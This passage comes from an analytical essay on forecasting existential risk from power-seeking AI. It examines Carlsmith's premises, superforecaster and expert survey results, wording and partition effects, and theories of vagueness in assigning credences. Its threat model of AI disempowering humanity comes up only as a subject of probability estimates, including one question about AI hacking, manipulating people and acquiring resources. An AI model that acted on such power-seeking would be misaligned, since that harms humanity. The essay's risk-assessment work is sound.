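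A premise can also become stricter in ways unrelated to planning depth. "Level 4 or above, and approved by an independent safety evaluator" is harder to satisfy than "level 4 or above", but if the evaluators are competent, the systems that satisfy it are safer. The tightened definition of strategic awareness similarly counts only systems on sale to the public. A company might keep its most dangerous system for internal use, so the conditional risk for public systems could be lower than for all systems. In such cases, a forecaster who assumes that a stricter premise always means more dangerous systems would raise the conditional risk when they should lower it.

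### Different numbers from the same beliefs

Two forecasters with the same beliefs about where AI is heading can give very different probabilities for "deep planners" if they use different cut-offs. Given the beliefs in the example, a forecaster who means level 3 or above would say 70%, while one who means level 5 would say 15%.

Readers can see this when forecasters state the cut-off together with the pass probability and the conditional risk. The first forecaster reports level 3, 70% and 12.4%, while the second reports level 5, 15% and 30%. Their passing risks are 8.7% and 4.5%. If they share one view of the world, the difference of 4.2 points must come from levels 3 and 4. Those levels have a combined probability of 55%, so their average risk is 7.6%, which is plausible for planners shallower than level 5. The reports are therefore compatible, and each forecaster can confirm the agreement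 by giving numbers for the other's cut-off.

Some pairs of reports can't come from the same beliefs. If the first forecaster's conditional risk were 5%, their passing risk at level 3 would be 3.5%. The second forecaster's is 4.5% at level 5 alone. Every future that reaches level 5 also reaches level 3, so the risk at level 3 can't be lower, and the two forecasters must disagree about AI. People who give the same pass probability for different cut-offs also disagree about the world. Someone who gives 40% to level 3 or above expects shallower planners than someone who gives 40% to level 4 or above.

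The definition of the harm can cause the same confusion as the definition of the system. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) compares the probability that one interaction with an AI system causes harm with the probability that at least one interaction does during a year. If each conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and people have three million independent conversations in a year, the yearly probability is 95%. Two people could therefore agree about the system while one calls the harm extremely unlikely and the other calls it almost certain.

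### Scenarios that precise wording leaves out

The tightened definition of strategic awareness confirms Carlsmith's worry that precise wording can exclude relevant scenarios. It excludes a system that a company never sells, and one that understands political power very well but scores badly on questions about computing. The clarity test can't detect such omissions, because a clairvoyant could answer the question as worded even if it were the wrong question to ask.

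The estimate still covers excluded scenarios unless the forecaster reports only the passing risk. Suppose "level 4 or above" becomes "level 4 or above on a public software test", which leaves out systems that plan deeply only when persuading people. The pass probability might fall from 40% to 30% and the passing risk from 7.5% to 6.0%, making the conditional risk 20%. The 1.5 points removed from the passing risk are added to the 1.4 points already outside the premise, so the total is still 8.9%. The looser original wording doesn't reliably include these systems either, because readers will disagree about whether they count.

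A precise premise can also be broad. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions with definite outcomes. One question, about a warning of power-seeking, resolves as "yes" if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has shown any of several behaviours, including hacking, manipulating people and acquiring significant resources. The $5 million threshold is precise, but the question covers many scenarios because any of the listed behaviours counts. McCaslin and colleagues also asked how each forecaster's estimate of extinction would change if the answer was "yes" and if it was "no", which gave them a risk estimate for each side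 of the cut-off.

The results give the objection some support, because no single precise question covered most of what the eight forecasters wanted to know about extinction. Judging by their answers, questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative about extinction as popular questions on forecasting platforms. But the most informative question scored only about 6% of the maximum, and the one about power-seeking scored 1.6%.

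Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a portfolio of questions for this reason. Some should have answers that anyone can check, even if their relevance is doubtful, and others should be plainly relevant, even if they are hard to settle. They also suggest choosing early warning signs that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with each other, so that each adds information. A forecaster could have one premise about planning in software and another about planning in persuasion. To get the total risk, the forecaster would add the risks from futures that satisfy each premise, subtract the risk from futures that satisfy both, since it has been counted twice, and add the risk from futures that satisfy neither.

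## How forecasters respond when the definition changes

A group of forecasters answered Carlsmith's six questions, and their answers are the most direct evidence on whether people follow the rules for moving a cut-off when they make real forecasts.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

In September 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected reviews of Carlsmith's report from 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-run questions in forecasting tournaments. It classed ten of them as AI experts. According to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, they completed nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers. The main addition was a question about whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a different answer from estimating the outcome directly.

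The forecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. After a last round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's final forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Working alone, 2022 | Final round, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
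| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The forecasters and Carlsmith nearly agree up to the fourth premise. The forecasters' final medians imply a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 13.5%. Almost all of their disagreement is about what happens after that damage. A loose reading of "APS system" would produce high probabilities for the early premises and low ones for the later premises, because it includes many mild systems. A forecaster who read the term exactly as Carlsmith did but had more confidence in people's ability to regain control would also give this pattern.

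The direct estimate of 1% is about five times the product, but this may not be a case of the multiple stage fallacy. Such a gap can arise without anyone making a mistake, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's own product. Suppose three people give two premises 10% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. The three people's own products are 1%, 9% and 9%, so their median product is 9%. In the 2022 round, the product was 0.9%, higher than the median overall estimate of 0.3%.

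The individual answers from 2022 are more informative. About a dozen of the 21 respondents gave an overall estimate that matches the product of their premise probabilities. They had probably just multiplied, so their overall estimates are no check on those probabilities. Two others gave overall estimates far above the product, one 15% against a product of 0.4% and the other 5% against 0.007%.

### Two thresholds in one study

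Good Judgment also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. The group's final median was 40% by 2070, half the 80% it gave to APS systems being feasible by then. Carlsmith pointed out that the two figures are compatible because the thresholds differ, but left open whether the difference justifies such a large gap.

The gap probably owes little to the fact that the first premise requires only that APS systems be possible and affordable to build, while the other question was whether AGI will exist. The group put the chance of strong incentives at 90%, which leaves a 72% chance that companies both can build APS systems and have good reason to. If AGI would count as an APS system, 32 of those points belong to futures in which companies can build such systems and want to, yet no AGI exists by 2070. Such futures are easier to imagine if an APS system need only beat the best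 humans at hacking than if it must do most important work. The gap suggests that many of the superforecasters had a fairly undemanding system in mind.

Their risk estimates also rise, as expected. Dividing an overall risk of 1% by a pass probability of 80% gives a conditional risk of about 1.3% for APS systems. For the stricter threshold, the group gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control, conditional on AGI by 2070. But the AGI question counted catastrophes up to 2200, 130 years past the deadline in Carlsmith's question, so the later deadline may explain more of the rise than the stricter definition does.

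A cleaner test would have one person answer the same questions under two definitions. One of the ten AI experts did so, giving separate forecasts for two definitions of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith found that entering both sets distorted the medians, so he averaged them in the public spreadsheet:

| Premise | Average of the two forecasts | Furthest apart they could be |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 91.5% | 83% and 100% |
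| Incentives | 89% | 78% and 100% |
| Alignment difficulty | 49% | 0% and 98% |
| High-impact failures | 0.054% | 0% and 0.108% |
| Disempowerment | 29% | 0% and 58% |
| Catastrophe | 78% | 56% and 100% |

The right-hand column follows from the averages because probabilities must be between 0% and 100%. Switching definitions changed this forecaster's probability for the first premise by at most 17 percentage points, so they thought both kinds of system were likely by 2070. The averages don't show whether the forecaster gave the stricter definition the lower probability, or whether they then revised the later premises.

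Averaging across definitions can also produce numbers that fit neither definition. In the five-level example, a cut-off at level 3 has a pass probability of 70% and a conditional risk of 12.4%, and a cut-off at level 5 has 15% and 30%. The averages are 42.5% and 21.2%. Their product is 9.0%, which exceeds the total risk of 8.9% even though both original pairs were correct. The expert's averaged premises multiply to about 0.005%, while the averaged overall estimate is 0.1%. Averaging can't explain the whole difference, because even the most extreme pair of forecasts in the table would have an average product of only 0.03%. At least one of the overall estimates must not have been calculated by multiplying the premises.

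### From 10% to more than 99%

The 12 reviewers who answered before the superforecasters gave the first premise probabilities from 10% (the philosopher David Wallace) to more than 99% (the anonymous computer scientist). The other estimates ranged from 25% to 90%.

Reviewers could produce most of that spread just by reading the premise differently, much as moving the cut-off in the five-level example changes the pass probability from 90% to 15%. The whole spread could also come from differences in what they believe, and readers can't tell which is the cause when each reviewer gives only a single number.

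The forecasters' later answers sometimes help show whether they disagreed about AI or only about the definition. Wallace gave 10% for the first premise and 2% overall, a conditional risk of 20%, while the philosopher Ben Levinstein gave 75% and 12%. If they shared the same view of the world and Levinstein only read "APS system" more loosely, his reading would cover 65 more points of probability and 10 more points of risk, so the average risk in the added futures would be about 15%. A looser reading should add milder systems with a somewhat lower risk, so the numbers are compatible with complete agreement about AI. However, Wallace's main objections included longer timelines, as did those of the two reviewers with the next-lowest figures, Leopold Aschenbrenner (25%) and Garfinkel (30%). This makes it more likely that the low answers reflect beliefs about the pace of progress.

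Different readings of the definition cannot explain the gaps between some of the other estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave 77% for the first premise and 65% overall, while the computer scientist's overall estimate was below 0.001%. If the two had differed only in that the computer scientist used a looser definition, the computer scientist's overall estimate would have been at least 65%, because every future that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. Thorstad gave 75% for the first premise, almost the same as Kokotajlo, but his overall estimate was 0.00002%.

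Agreeing on a definition beforehand makes the source of such disagreements easier to find. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to study AI risk for eight weeks. It defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics' median probability for powerful AI by 2100 was 90% and the worried group's was 88%, but their medians for an existential catastrophe from AI by then were 0.12% and 20%. The definition can't explain that gap, because both groups used the same one and thought powerful AI about equally likely.

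The worried group and the sceptics disagreed about what such a system would be able to do. The worried group's median forecast for when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that causing severe harm would take strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. In the sceptics' view, a premise about cognitive performance can therefore come true centuries before the event that makes it alarming.

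### One group, several definitions of advanced AI

The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares their answers under several definitions. "Advanced AI" had to pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test (passing as human in conversation) and learning an old video game from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date for it was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that would transform the world as profoundly. This definition is much more demanding than the four tests, so a lower probability makes sense.

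Other answers are inconsistent. The survey defined "transformative AI" as any scenario in which world output in some year exceeds 115% of the highest output in any earlier year. Superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070. When asked for the probability of the same growth by 2100, with no mention of AI, they gave a median of 3%. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because growth by 2070 also counts as growth by 2100.

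| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

The medians are good evidence that some respondents contradicted themselves. If each person's probability for 2100 had been at least as high as their probability for 2070, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high too. It was lower, and the equal group sizes make it unlikely that different people answered the two questions. Perhaps the label "transformative AI" brought to mind a vivid story of machines speeding up the economy, while a growth rate alone reminded respondents of the long history of slower growth. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and respondents may have answered quickly.

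Forecasts also depend on who decides whether AI has reached the threshold. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, which is higher than the 13% they later gave to AGI existing by 2070. The two are compatible if they expected Bostrom to use a looser definition than the survey's. Anyone who compared the results without checking how each question defined AGI would conclude that the group's forecasts had fallen sharply within months.

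### Every task and every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers show the largest effect of wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on surveys from 2022 and 2023 that repeated questions first asked in 2016. The 2016 survey (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) had 352 respondents, 21% of the researchers invited. In all three surveys, some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 and 2023, both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

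| Survey | Respondents in the whole survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines doing every occupation better is between 69 and 104 years later than the date for every task. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task better should be able to do every occupation better, or very nearly, so the date for occupations should be no later, or only slightly later. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations, with the question assigned at random. No individual had to contradict themselves, but differences in belief between two large random groups can't explain a gap of seven decades.

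Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the difference. The task question included an extra instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds that respondents may have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines despite the instruction not to. If either explanation is true, the two groups were forecasting different events and could both have been right.

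The gap matters for Carlsmith's first premise because one of the outside forecasts he used was a survey estimate of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. If he had used the estimate for occupations, which came from the same kind of experts, AI by 2070 would have looked much less likely.

Changing the threshold openly seems to have had less effect. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked when machines would perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a lower bar than the 2016 survey's requirement of every task, yet the median date was 2060, only one year earlier than in 2016's survey. The samples and years differ, so this is weak evidence that researchers ignored the change. Many of them may be answering a general question about "human-level AI" regardless of the wording.

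The format of a question changes answers even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which machines would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of doing every task, while the other half gave the probability for fixed years. Respondents who named years put an even chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

These dates are now mostly of historical interest. For example, the median date on the forecasting platform Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five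 times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, experts expect it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047.

This definition is careful, but a footnote in the same document describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Because a panel vote decides the outcome, a forecaster also has to predict how panellists will interpret the definition.

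The choice of respondents can affect a forecast more than the choice of definition. In the 2025 round of a forecasting survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. That is about two decades earlier than the date for 90% of tasks, even though "every cognitive task" is the stricter definition in most respects.

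### How the list of possibilities changes the answer

Psychologists have studied these effects on subjects far from AI. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

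P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If a description covers several possibilities without naming them, naming them can only add support:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose a forecaster gives "level 4 or above" a support of 2 and "below level 4" a support of 3. The judged probability of deep planners is then 2/5, or 40%. If the forecaster instead considers level 4 and level 5 separately, with supports of 1.5 and 1, the judged probability of the same event rises to 2.5/5.5, or about 45%.

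Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking Stanford students how likely different causes of death were for a person chosen at random from those who die in the United States each year. Students who judged natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average was 32% for the whole category, while the averages for accident, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

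Something similar may have happened when Grace and colleagues asked about extinction. Of the researchers who estimated the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 47% gave at least 10%. Another random group considered only cases caused by a human inability to control advanced AI, and 51% gave at least 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely, but naming a cause may have made it seem so. The four-point difference could also be due to chance, with 1,321 people in one group and 661 in the other. Support theory might also help explain the gap between tasks and occupations, since thinking of surgeons and then of the last job to be automated gives people concrete reasons to expect delay.

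Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a related effect, partition dependence, in five studies published in 2005. They gave people a complete set of categories and varied how they divided the range. The answers were biased towards equal probabilities for all the categories on offer. Fox and Clemen's explanation is that people start from an even split and adjust it too little. A simple version of this is

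judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w/n

where n is the number of categories and w is the weight a person gives to the even split. Take the forecaster in the five-level example, who believes that level 5 has a 15% chance, and let w be 0.2. Asked about all five levels, the forecaster gives level 5 a probability of 16%. Asked only whether the deepest planners will reach level 5, yes or no, the same forecaster gives 22%. Multiplied by the 30% risk at that level, the answers imply passing risks of 4.8% and 6.6%. Turning a scale into a yes-or-no premise can thus inflate the probability of an unlikely category before any arithmetic with the other premises begins.

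Surveys about AI often present such categories. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticises a question that offered only slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, when even the slow scenario involved a good deal of progress. No category matched the view of someone who expected less. If people start by dividing probability evenly among the scenarios, adding a fourth for less progress would also lower their starting point for rapid progress from 33% to 25%.

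In Fox and Clemen's studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, though experts in decision analysis still showed it. Kelly See, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2006) had people watch sequences of coloured shapes and then judge how likely each colour or shape was. The participants' judgements fell between the frequencies they had seen and an even split across the possible values, and those who were more confident in what they had learned were generally less biased. Forecasters can't watch a sequence of AI transitions, so they mostly can't reduce the bias this way.

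Forecasting skill may partly help people adjust their estimates when a question changes. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment by the psychologist Barbara Mellers on the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad. Ordinary forecasters gave his regime a 40% chance of falling within three months, and a separate group of them gave it 41% within six months. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, correctly assigning a higher probability to the longer period. However, superforecasters later rated the same burst of economic growth more likely by 2070 than by 2100.

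## Setting probabilities when the cut-off is vague

A forecaster can know exactly how deeply a system plans and still not know whether to call it an agentic planner. Suppose the deepest planners are at level 3 of the five-level example, and nobody has said which levels count as agentic planning. The claim "the deepest planners are agentic planners" would be clearly false at level 1 and clearly true at level 5. Level 3 is a borderline case, and more tests of planning depth won't settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases.

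Uncertainty about whether a term applies can produce the same probability as uncertainty about what AI systems will be like. Suppose Ann is certain that the deepest planners will be at level 3, and is half inclined to call such systems agentic planners. Raj is sure that level 5 counts and level 1 doesn't, and thinks the deepest planners are equally likely to be at either. Both give a 50% probability that the deepest planners will be agentic planners. But by the example's risk curve, Ann should put the risk of catastrophe at 4%, while Raj should put it at 15%, the average of 0% and 30%. Raj would also have a reason to measure planning depth, while Ann would learn nothing new from the measurement. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* argues more generally against merging the two kinds of uncertainty into one number, because two rational people with the same preferences and the same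 merged number can make different decisions.

### What the main theories imply

Timothy Williamson's view, epistemicism, holds that even a vague word has a sharp cut-off, but nobody can find out where it is, so we can't know whether the word applies in borderline cases. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, sets out one of Williamson's arguments. An utterance of "TW is thin" is either true or false. We don't know that TW is thin, and we don't know that he isn't, so there is something we don't know. A forecaster who accepts epistemicism should spread probability over the places where the cut-off for "agentic planner" might be. On this view, the clairvoyant of the clarity test, who knows every fact, could say whether even a loosely worded premise is true.

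Many philosophers find the hidden line implausible. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, imagines that we know everything relevant about Joe's income, assets, debts and society, and still can't say whether he is rich. Field thinks there is no further fact to discover about whether Joe is rich, whereas physics may contain facts that nobody can ever discover, such as details of the inside of a black hole.

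Kit Fine's theory, supervaluationism, does not assume a hidden cut-off. As Keefe (2016) explains in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, the theory counts a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable cut-offs for "agentic planner" are levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. The claim "they are agentic planners" is then true at level 5, false at level 1, and neither at levels 2 to 4. But "they are agentic planners or they aren't" is true at every level, because one half of the sentence is true wherever the cut-off is placed.

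It is less clear what credence a supervaluationist should have at level 3. Keefe, who is sympathetic to the theory, thinks it leaves this open. People looking at a borderline case may reasonably half-believe the claim, not believe it, or refuse to answer. But some supervaluationists measure the share of acceptable cut-offs on which a claim is true, and a forecaster could use that share as a credence.

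Field proposes a stricter rule, on which credence in a claim is the probability that the claim is determinately true. If D means "it is determinate that", the rule is

credence in A = P(DA)

In the example, only level 5 makes the claim determinately true and only level 1 makes it determinately false. The credence that the deepest planners are agentic planners is therefore 15%, and the credence that they aren't is 10%. The other 75% is the probability that the case is borderline. Ordinary probabilities for a claim and its negation must add up to 100%. Field takes a lower total as the sign that someone regards the claim as possibly indeterminate. Under this rule, Ann, who is certain of level 3, should give 0% to both the claim and its negation.

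Other philosophers think truth itself comes in degrees, so that "a level 3 system is an agentic planner" might be half true. To account for uncertainty as well, Nicholas J. J. Smith equates credence with expected truth value, the average degree of truth weighted by the probability of each possibility. Keefe gives the example of Don, who is equally likely to be one of two heights. Keefe uses letters for the degrees of truth, but if "Don is tall" would be true to degree 0.2 at one height and 0.6 at the other, the credence that he is tall should be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

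Dorothy Edgington also uses degrees, which she calls verities. Decock and Douven (2017) describe them as degrees of closeness to clear truth, and defend her assumption that they follow the rules of probability. Smith's degrees don't follow those rules, because on his theory "A and B" is as true as its less true part, and "A or B" is as true as its truer part.

Stephen Schiffer thinks there are two kinds of partial belief. Standard partial belief is like being 60% confident that it will rain. Vagueness-related partial belief is the ambivalence somebody feels about whether a balding man is bald, which more information about his hair wouldn't remove. Schiffer holds that only standard partial belief has to follow the rules of probability.

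### Two routes to 54.5%

Suppose the claim "the deepest planners are agentic planners" has these degrees of truth at the five levels. The probabilities are those from the start of the example.

| Level | Probability | Degree of truth | Probability × truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.1 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.9 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 15% | 1 | 15.0% |
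| Total | 100% | | 54.5% |

The expected truth value is 54.5%, so that should be the forecaster's credence according to Smith.

Suppose a forecaster agrees with Williamson that there is a sharp line and thinks it lies at level 2, 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The probability of reaching the line is 90% if it is at level 2, falling to 15% if it is at level 5.

| Where the line is | Chance that it is there | Probability of reaching it | Product |
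|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 10% | 90% | 9.0% |
| Level 3 | 40% | 70% | 28.0% |
| Level 4 | 40% | 40% | 16.0% |
| Level 5 | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 54.5% |

The answers match because the chance that a level counts is the same as its degree of truth. A level 3 system counts if the line is at level 2 or level 3, which has a chance of 10% + 40% = 50%. A level 4 system counts with a chance of 90%. In symbols, let pᵢ be the probability that the deepest planners are at level i, and w_c the chance that the line is at level c. The average over possible lines is

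Σ_c w_c × P(level ≥ c) = Σᵢ pᵢ × P(line ≤ i)

Both sides sum pᵢw_c over every pair of level i and line c in which the level reaches the line, grouped by line on the left and by level on the right. If the degree of truth at level i equals P(line ≤ i), the right side is the expected truth value.

The same sum gives 54.5% for Edgington's verities and for supervaluationists who weight the acceptable lines at 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. But Williamson interprets the 50% at level 3 as the chance that a claim is wholly true, whereas Smith takes it to mean that the claim is certain to be half true.

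Schiffer would keep the standard and vagueness-related parts of the 54.5% belief separate. MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* shows how Schiffer mixes the two kinds, using the example of a man whose number of hairs is unknown. The same method gives a standard belief of 15% that the planners are agentic planners, from level 5, and a vagueness-related belief of 39.5%, from levels 2 to 4. The corresponding figures for their not being agentic planners are 10% and 35.5%, and the four add up to 100%.

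### Objections to using the expected truth value

Keefe mainly objects that Smith's formula uses the actual degree of truth rather than the believer's opinion of it. If Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, the formula gives them the same credence that Tek is tall, even though Bob might apply the word "tall" more readily than Cam. Forecasters can avoid this problem by entering their own judgements of the degree of truth, and the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the example are best understood as such judgements.

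Keefe also doubts that people have such exact attitudes to borderline cases. Degrees of belief are supposed to show in what people do, yet somebody who wants coffee may have no inclination to drink a mixture halfway between coffee and tea. Decision analysts use bets to elicit probabilities, which would work for the levels because somebody could eventually measure planning depth and pay the winner. But nobody could settle an ordinary bet on whether a level 3 system is an agentic planner. Smith advises against making such bets and describes another kind that pays in proportion to the degree of truth. Keefe calls this kind unworkable because people couldn't agree on the payout.

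There is also an argument from accuracy. Suppose, on a degree theory, that somebody has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. If the claim is true to degree d, its negation is true to degree 1 − d, and the sum of the squared errors is

(0.6 − d)² + (0.6 − (1 − d))² = 2(0.5 − d)² + 0.02

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have an error of 2(0.5 − d)², which is smaller by 0.02 whatever d is. In *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics*, J. Robert G. Williams (2012) proves more generally that rational credences are weighted averages of the possible truth values, even when those values aren't just true and false.

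A forecaster can't use this argument to choose a theory, because each theory supplies its own numbers to average. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, calls such a number a "cognitive load", the degree of belief that somebody who knew everything would have in a claim with a given status. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, point out that a status between true and false could require a credence of 0, ½ or 1, or the absence of any credence. If levels 2 to 4 all have that status, these three numbers give the premise a probability of 15% (Field's answer), 52.5% or 90%. The Dutch book argument, which says that incoherent credences expose people to guaranteed losses, depends on a similar choice, because someone must decide how much a bet on a borderline claim pays. Gil Sanchez and colleagues doubt that the usual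 version works outside classical logic.

### Negations and conjunctions

The theories that agree on 54.5% can still disagree about longer sentences built from the same claim.

| Theory | They are | They aren't | They are or they aren't | They are and they aren't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp but unknown line | 54.5% | 45.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Edgington's verities | 54.5% | 45.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Smith's expected truth value | 54.5% | 45.5% | 80.5% | 19.5% |
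| Field's rule | 15% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

Smith's 19.5% comes from the borderline levels. At level 3, the claim and its negation are both half true, so by his rule their conjunction is also half true. At levels 2 and 4, the conjunction is true to degree 0.1. A forecaster who finds it absurd to give 19.5% to a contradiction has a reason to reject the rule, though defenders can reply that people do describe borderline cases by saying "it is and it isn't".

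Conjunctions of different claims are more important for risk estimates, because Carlsmith's APS label requires three properties at once. MacFarlane gives an example with two coins. If both are fair, the chance that both land heads is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But suppose one is borderline shiny and the other borderline old, and after inspecting them we half-believe that the first is shiny and half-believe that the second is old. It doesn't seem irrational to half-believe both claims together. Schiffer accepts this and says that vagueness-related belief in a conjunction of two borderline claims should equal the lower of the two beliefs.

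Suppose a system is known to be a borderline case of advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, with a credence of 50% for each. The credence that it is an APS system is then 50% by Schiffer's rule or Smith's, and 0% by Field's. If each term has a sharp cut-off and the positions of the cut-offs are independent, the credence is 12.5%. It would be about 35% if the positions had the correlation of 0.8 used earlier for the properties themselves. Some correlation is plausible, since a reader who interprets one term strictly will probably interpret the others strictly too.

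Taking the lower number also has strange results. In another of MacFarlane's examples, adapted from Keefe, Tek is taller than Tim, both are borderline tall, and someone believes to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. The rule gives 0.4 to the belief that both are tall. But the belief that Tek isn't tall is also 0.5, so the rule gives 0.4 to the belief that Tim is tall and Tek isn't, even though Tim is shorter. Similarly, for planners, the rule gives "level 2 counts and level 3 doesn't" 10%, the same as "both count". With a single line, the first claim gets 0% wherever the line is, because a line low enough to include level 2 also includes level 3. Probabilities over possible lines handle this case better, while taking the lower number seems more natural for the two coins.

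### What vagueness does to the risk

Whichever theory is right, the risk at level 3 is 4% whether or not a system at that level is called an agentic planner, so a forecaster can work out the total risk without deciding what the term means. The meaning matters only for working out how much of the total falls under the premise. One way to divide the risk is to multiply each level's contribution by the degree of truth at that level.

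| Level | Contribution to total risk | Degree of truth | Inside the premise | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.18% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.5 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 0.9 | 2.70% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 1 | 4.50% | 0.00% |
| Total | 8.9% | | 7.82% | 1.08% |

About 7.8 percentage points of the risk fall inside the premise and 1.1 outside, and the total is still 8.9%. Field's rule requires a third category for borderline cases, which holds the 4.4 points from levels 2 to 4. The 4.5 points from level 5 fall inside the premise, and none fall outside. Reporting only the risk from clear agentic planners would therefore leave out almost half of the total.

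The conditional risk has to match the vague premise too. Dividing the passing risk of 7.82% by the premise's probability of 54.5% gives 14.3%. Multiplying 54.5% by 18.75%, the conditional risk for a line at level 4, would give 10.2%, which is more than the total risk. Averaging the conditional risks for the four possible lines also overstates the risk, as averaging across two definitions did earlier. The forecaster should calculate the passing risk for each line and then average the results, which gives 7.82% again.

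### When to average over possible lines

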